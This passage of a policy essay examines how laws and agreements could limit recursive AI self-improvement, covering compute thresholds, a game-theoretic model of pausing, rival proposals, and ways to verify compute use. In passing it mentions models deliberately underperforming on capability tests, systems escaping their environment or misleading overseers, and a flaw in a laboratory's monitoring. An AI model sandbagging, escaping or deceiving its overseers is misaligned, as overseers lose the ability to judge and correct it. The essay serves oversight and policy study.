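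An automatic schedule would be faster, but it could be badly wrong. If a law cut the threshold by two-thirds each year while efficiency grew sixfold a year, the threshold after two years would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, four times what a developer would need to match the original 10²⁶ model. A much steeper schedule would soon cover university projects and small companies. It would be better to measure the change in efficiency with a reference model, as a company can do for its compute budget, and let a named official adjust the threshold within limits that the law sets.

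The trigger could instead count a developer's total research compute over a year. This would cover the 400 experiments, the final run and the agents that ran them. A company could avoid the trigger by recording research as customer service or by moving experiments to a partner, so regulators would need billing and electricity records to check.

New York's original act applied to developers that had spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. A spending threshold can cover a research laboratory with no sales, but as chips get cheaper, developers can do larger training runs without reaching it. At $2 per chip-hour and the Commission's assumptions about chip speed, 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $112 million. If the price halved, the same run would cost $56 million and fall below a $100 million threshold.

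Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report to governments, in confidence, how they distribute their compute and what share of their research spending goes to capital such as chips rather than to staff. A rising capital share could be a sign that AI is replacing researchers. But if a company spends $900 million on chips and $100 million on staff, halving the price of chips would lower the capital share from 90% to 82% without any change in the research.

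Regulators could also test what models can do. Europe's law lets the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP if its abilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Tests measure danger more directly than compute does, but they can be run only after at least some of the training. A developer could run weak tests, or test the model with fewer tools than its own staff use with it. The model might also deliberately do badly.

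These problems are worse when the developer runs the tests and judges the results. The forum post *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticises the system card for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, on these grounds. Outside groups had tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking, and whether it underperformed on purpose, but not its ability to improve AI. The post calls for independent bodies to decide when a model has crossed a danger level. It also suggests a more concrete level, based on whether AI could write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, which it estimates takes a good researcher about two months without AI.

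A law could instead depend on how much of the research AI does. Fist and colleagues want officials to specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. Chan and colleagues mention that policymakers may have to decide on minimum levels of human involvement. Either approach would target the improvement loop directly, but measures of AI's share of research, such as Anthropic's index, are still weak. A company could also move a task from "autonomous" to "leads" by adding a nominal human approval at the end.

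Duties on internal use would depend on an event, such as the first time a new model works on its successor. The National Law Review published a proposal that firms classify systems by how independently they operate and require documented human approval before a model modifies itself or builds its successor. This rule would cover an agent that rewrites its own tools as well as a new model from a small training run. The rule would have the same loopholes as a waiting period, such as the use of unfinished checkpoints, so the law would need the same definitions.

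The same article suggests that regulators could prohibit particular conduct, such as a system escaping its permitted environment or misleading its overseers. Developers could not get around such a ban by using less compute. But the ban depends on somebody noticing the conduct, and OpenAI took nine days to discover the July attack on Hugging Face.

### Compute as a first filter

A duty on internal use with no size limit would cover a student who asks a model to help write training code for a class project. A compute threshold easily excludes such cases. A company can work out in an afternoon that it is far below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the law doesn't apply to it. No other trigger gives such a clear answer so early, and California's legislators had this in mind when they wrote that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

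A crude compute threshold does little harm if crossing it only requires a company to file a short notice. Mistakes matter much more if the threshold alone decides whether a company may train a model. To allow for models that the threshold wrongly includes, the EU lets a provider argue that its model is less capable than its compute implies. The provider must still comply with its duties while the Commission considers the argument, and it can't win the argument by promising safeguards.

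A law could therefore use compute to decide who has to register, and other tests to decide what needs approval. Here is one possible version:

1. A developer registers if it expects any model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or expects its total research compute for the year to exceed 10²⁶.
2. A registered developer needs a named person's written approval before a new model works on AI research, or before a research agent makes lasting changes to its own code, evaluator or weights.
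3. The regulator can require an unregistered developer to register if its model performs as well as those of registered developers.
4. An official reviews both compute figures every six months, using the cost of retraining a reference model.

The table compares this rule with current laws in four cases. "States" means California, New York and Illinois.

| Case | EU threshold | States' threshold | Combined rule |
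|---|---|---|---|
| One training run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Above | Above | Registration |
| 400 experiments totalling 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and a final run of 8 × 10²⁴ | Below, if the exemption for experiments applies | Below | Registration, because of the yearly total |
| A distilled model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, from a company with little other research | Below | Below | Registration only if the regulator notices the model's ability |
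| A research agent at a registered developer rewrites its own tools, using 2 × 10²² FLOP | No new crossing | No new crossing | Approval before the change takes effect |

In the last case, California might require a new public report if the developer released the changed system to customers. But the developer decides in its own framework how large a modification must be to require a new report, and it could set that threshold too high to cover the agent's edit.

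The distilled model remains the hardest to detect. Its developer has no duty to register, so the regulator would have to find it by testing public models or from a tip. The parent model's developer may have noticed unusually heavy use by one customer, and the law could require developers to report such use. If the new model is never released outside the company that made it, that report may be the regulator's only warning.

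## Making a limit bind several developers

A registration rule binds only the developers its law covers, and no country has passed such a law. For now, each company sets its own limits, and these differ. Anthropic put off pretraining its next model while Google kept releasing new ones. Freedom Bunker quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

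### What one company's pause achieves

Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish much less than a joint pause because it would mainly change who leads.

Suppose company X will finish a next-generation model in four months, and company Y will finish a similar one in seven. If X pauses for two months, the first model of that generation arrives two months late. If X pauses for a year, Y's model arrives first, in month seven, so the delay is only three months. A leader acting alone can delay the frontier by no more than its own lead, and a company in second place can't delay it at all.

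The calculation assumes that Y learns nothing from X. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese companies learn a good deal from American ones. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less capable models to distil from, and worse algorithms and models to steal. Y's model would then arrive later too, and X's pause would gain more than three months.

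A pause can also produce evidence. Amodei argued in September that extra time would have helped little in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack. Today's models do both, so researchers can study the problem, and he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. OpenAI's September halt is a small example, because the security weaknesses its agents found were worth knowing about even if no rival stopped.

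To spread good safety practices, Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in it. thezvi likes this tactic but considers Anthropic's own standard "woefully inadequate". On that view, a company that pushes to the front so that others will copy it may speed up the race more than it improves safety.

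### A game between two developers

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, analyses the choice as a game. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1. Each start also causes expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer equally. If the risks add up, each player's result is:

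- both start: 1 − 2r
- only you start: 1 − r
- only your rival starts: −r
- neither starts: 0

The table gives your result for three levels of risk, and for a version in which a second start adds no further danger.

| Risk | Both start | Only you start | Only your rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4, risks add up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 |
| r = 3/4, risks add up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 |
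| r = 3/2, risks add up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |
| r = 3/2, risks don't add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 |

In the first row, both players start and both end up better off than if neither had.

The second row is a Prisoner's Dilemma. If your rival starts, you get −1/2 by starting and −3/4 by holding back. If your rival holds back, you get 1/4 by starting and 0 by holding back. Starting is better for each of you whatever the other does, so you both end up with −1/2 when you could both have had 0.

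In the third row, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player, because it brings a benefit of 1 and damage of 3/2.

The last row describes a world where either every such process ends in disaster or none does, so starting one is as dangerous as starting two. You should hold back if your rival does, but if your rival has already started, you may as well join in and get the benefit. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. Conitzer compares it to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them lights candles, the house may burn down anyway, so the other loses nothing by lighting some too. He suspects people would end up in this position only through habit, because both tenants used to burn tiny, harmless candles and only very large ones are now for sale.

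Anthropic's warning about pausing alone fits the last row best, because one player's restraint prevents no damage in that case. In the second row, one player's restraint halves the total damage but leaves that player worse off.

Conitzer expects the real situation to fall between the two versions. If a second start adds half as much damage as the first, both players get 1 − 1.5*r* when both start. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma when *r* is between 2/3 and 1, and a Stag Hunt when it is between 1 and 2. When *r* is above 2, each player does better by not starting, whatever the other does.

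The two games need different remedies. In the second row, starting is always better by 1/4, so deterring players from starting takes a penalty larger than that, such as a fine or the loss of a licence. In the last row, players mostly need confidence in each other. If you believe your rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives you −3/2 × (1 − p) on average, and starting gives you −1/2, so holding back is better when *p* is above 2/3. In general it is better when *p* is above 1/r, so players need less trust in each other when they think the technology is more dangerous. At *r* = 3, any probability above 1/3 is enough.

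Developers may disagree about how large the risk is. A developer who thinks *r* is 1/4 will start even if inspectors prove that everyone else has stopped, and only evidence about the risk itself would change that developer's mind. At an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, Conitzer's working group tried to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead. The conditions ranged from reducing software vulnerabilities to making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer concluded that the participants were imagining quite different outcomes.

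### Who would set the limit

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not propose a limit. Lifland and colleagues use "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of ability appear within a country or group of countries.

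Amodei's September essay proposes three steps. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. He notes that some useful agreements between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

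His November essay turns to legislation. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a Spanish-language report, sets out its five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses alignment, monitoring and security whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, and reports serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models for dangers in biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. Regulators can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
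3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outsiders roughly an employee's access.
4. **A speed limit.** A much more capable model may not help build its successors until a waiting period ends.
5. **Pacing.** An agency sets thresholds of ability, and a company may not train or deploy a model beyond one unless its safety has improved to match.

Amodei prefers the fifth principle to a cap on computing. Better algorithms weaken any fixed compute threshold. The principle avoids this problem, but it needs good tests of both ability and safety, and he proposes no values for either.

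A few hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they argue that even an AI system with the right values could escape control if it became too much smarter than the people overseeing it. Limits would rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improved, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. The first threshold would concern whether people can still supervise what models do. Altman and Brockman don't say where it should be, who would check it or what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

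The plan by Fist, Khan and colleagues, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, sets thresholds for risky research activities more than for models. A company that crossed one would be offered incentives to move computing power to safety work or to applications of existing AI. This would settle where the freed chips go, which OpenAI's August restriction on Astra left open, and would give the company something profitable to do with them. But a company might turn down the incentives if it thought it was about to pull ahead.

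The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wants action sooner. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) backs a call by the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, for countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Amodei's plan would instead let work continue until it meets a limit. Brakel does not define "limit the use", however, and companies already use AI to write most of their code.

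### Who could stop a run, and on what showing

| Proposal | Who could stop the work | What would justify stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's principles | A regulator | Unacceptable risk, or ability that has outrun safety |
| Altman and Brockman | Laboratories, through shared standards | Inadequate safeguards for the next threshold |
| Institute for Progress | The company, in response to government incentives | A named research activity has crossed its threshold |
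| Future of Life Institute | Companies, under pressure from governments | Nobody has yet made the practice safe |

Under Amodei's November principles, regulators could stop a training run before the model existed. The draft federal bill would apparently give the government much less power. Nathan Calvin and other policy researchers criticised it in October 2026, saying it would make it very hard for federal officials to halt dangerous AI.

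A law's burden of proof can matter as much as which official may act. When METR assessed Anthropic in October, much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Evidence like that would let a training run continue if a regulator had to prove that the model was dangerous, but would stop the run if the developer had to prove that the model was safe. A regulator with broad powers might never use them if its burden of proof were very high.

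Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, Common Dreams reports in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Officials would still have to decide when a model in training was about to become superintelligent.

### What inspectors would have to check

Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did so too, in a way that everyone could verify. It doubts that such verification is possible yet, because training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos". A silo is a large structure with one purpose, whereas a training run is a program in a data centre, where the same chips can be used to answer customers' questions an hour later. A developer that continues in secret could also take the lead, which gives everyone a strong reason to cheat. Countries have verified arms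 agreements before, such as the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, but Anthropic notes that building the inspections and the trust took decades.

| What to check | What inspectors can do now | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Count them with the owner's consent, and compare sales records with cloud bills | Chips that a company buys through intermediaries or rents abroad |
| Power | Read meters and grid records for large sites | What the chips are computing |
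| Workloads | Read a company's logs, if it allows this | Mislabelled jobs and altered logs |
| Ability | Test the models that a company hands over | Models it keeps back |

If a chip and its share of the cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, a training run on 50,000 chips needs 75 megawatts. A government would almost certainly notice a building that uses that much electricity. But the building would use about as much if the chips were serving customers, so an inspector has to see the workloads to tell whether the chips are being used for training.

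*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company could report its use of computing. The company would record the chip-hours of every job, along with the type of chip, the user, the model and the code or data. It would then adjust for differences between chips, sort the jobs into capability research and everything else, and publish the totals. In the paper's example, a company that isn't pacing uses 66% of its computing for capability research, while one that is pacing uses 20% for capability research and 51% to serve customers.

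Dean and Larsen conclude that this basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a company could falsify the record at several points between the chip and the published figure. They estimate that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company with 500,000 chips could still hide 30,000 of them, enough to do a 50,000-chip, 90-day run in 150 days. An audit of that quality would catch a company that had barely slowed down, but might miss one secret run.

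It would also depend on access to the company's premises, which a rival government might refuse. Brakel wants countries to invest in hardware verification, which could support a deal that includes both China and the United States. For example, a chip might keep a tamper-resistant record of its work, so an inspector would not have to trust the company's software.

Another possibility is to measure the models. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text:

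perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens)

If a model gives the two correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. A lower perplexity is better. Pretraining consists of lowering perplexity, so a regulator could follow it from early in a run.

Comparing laboratories is harder because perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens. If two models both give a word a probability of 1/16, the one that treats it as a single token has a perplexity of 16, while the one that splits it into two tokens has a perplexity of 4. Measuring per letter would fix this, but laboratories would also have to test their models on the same hidden text. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories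 and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much better at research during reinforcement learning with no change in the number that regulators were watching. OpenAI's figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The company has nevertheless promised to publish them, and Amodei welcomed the idea as a step towards a common measure.

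### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators could check much of what a meter can't measure. Amodei wants them to report incidents, verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI followed, and Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with them.

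Evaluators have so far had less access than employees, partly because companies want to protect trade secrets. They have still learned things that outsiders could not, such as the flaw in OpenAI's monitoring that METR and Redwood Research found.

Amodei models embedded evaluation on banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the bank alongside its employees. Those supervisors work for an authority that can punish the bank, whereas embedded evaluators currently rely on the company's permission, which it can withdraw. His third principle would make access compulsory. A law could go further by having the regulator choose the evaluators and letting them report directly to it, without the company approving the text.

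To check a joint limit, evaluators at different companies would also have to share findings. An evaluator at Anthropic can confirm that Anthropic has waited, but Anthropic's executives want to know whether Google has. The evaluators could answer a few agreed questions about every company, such as whether it has started a run above a certain size, and keep everything else confidential. An executive who got a "no" for each rival would have some reason to believe that they were holding back, and the probability that they are is what matters in Conitzer's last game.

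### What governments have agreed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), reports that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says that it recommends steps similar to embedded evaluators. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, so the accord covers most of the leading American developers. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that signed and then ignored it would risk embarrassment, and perhaps the president's anger, but no fine.

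The United States and China agreed in the same week to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold talks that Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November. If agents escaped from an American laboratory and attacked Chinese systems, the channel could help convince Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack. Neither side has agreed to limit anything or to admit inspectors.

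A group of heads of state issued "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" in late September. Brakel welcomed it as the first time heads of state had recognised that companies can't manage the risks alone. He also praised world leaders' calls for an international institution to govern AI.

### Objections to a common limit

Large firms may shape the rules to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, the start-up founder who called the regulator a single point of failure, also objects that rules for frontier laboratories favour companies that can afford many lawyers. Incumbents would write the rules and, as Freedom Bunker puts it, "close the club behind them". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning the race when he proposed to slow it. Anthropic later raised $81.3 billion when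 it listed its shares, 11 days before Amodei's second essay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

Amodei's rules would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers this. A start-up would pay nothing until it approached the frontier, but it would then face a large fixed cost. If compliance costs $50 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 10% for one that earns $500 million. A regulator could charge for inspections in proportion to the computing each company uses. The exemption also can't depend on size alone, because a small company that succeeded at recursive self-improvement would be as dangerous as a large one. Conitzer names several new companies that work on it, including one called Recursive.

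People who distrust the regulator also have a reasonable complaint, since an official who can stop any run can use that power to punish a company for its politics. One protection would be to have an agency's stop orders expire after 30 days unless an independent panel extends them. Another is to keep the courts involved. Amodei and Brakel both oppose giving companies immunity from lawsuits in exchange for accepting regulation. Without that immunity, people harmed by a model could still sue if the regulator had been too lenient.

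A third worry is that those who refuse to sign will gain, which is one of Amodei's reasons for rejecting a full pause. He would combine a slowdown with export controls on chips and limits on China's remote access to data centres. thezvi thinks this objection is weaker because the American lead is larger than Amodei believes. The lead is finite on either view, so the length of a slowdown has to depend on how far behind the non-signatories are. The signatories could write this into the agreement, with a review whenever a developer outside it came within, say, three months of the frontier.

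Delay also postpones AI's benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If a future treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would mean about 25,000 more deaths. This is a serious objection to delay, but it applies only to benefits that need the next model. A company might bring some benefits forward by moving chips from capability research to serving hospitals and drug developers, as the Institute for Progress and Dean and Larsen suggest.
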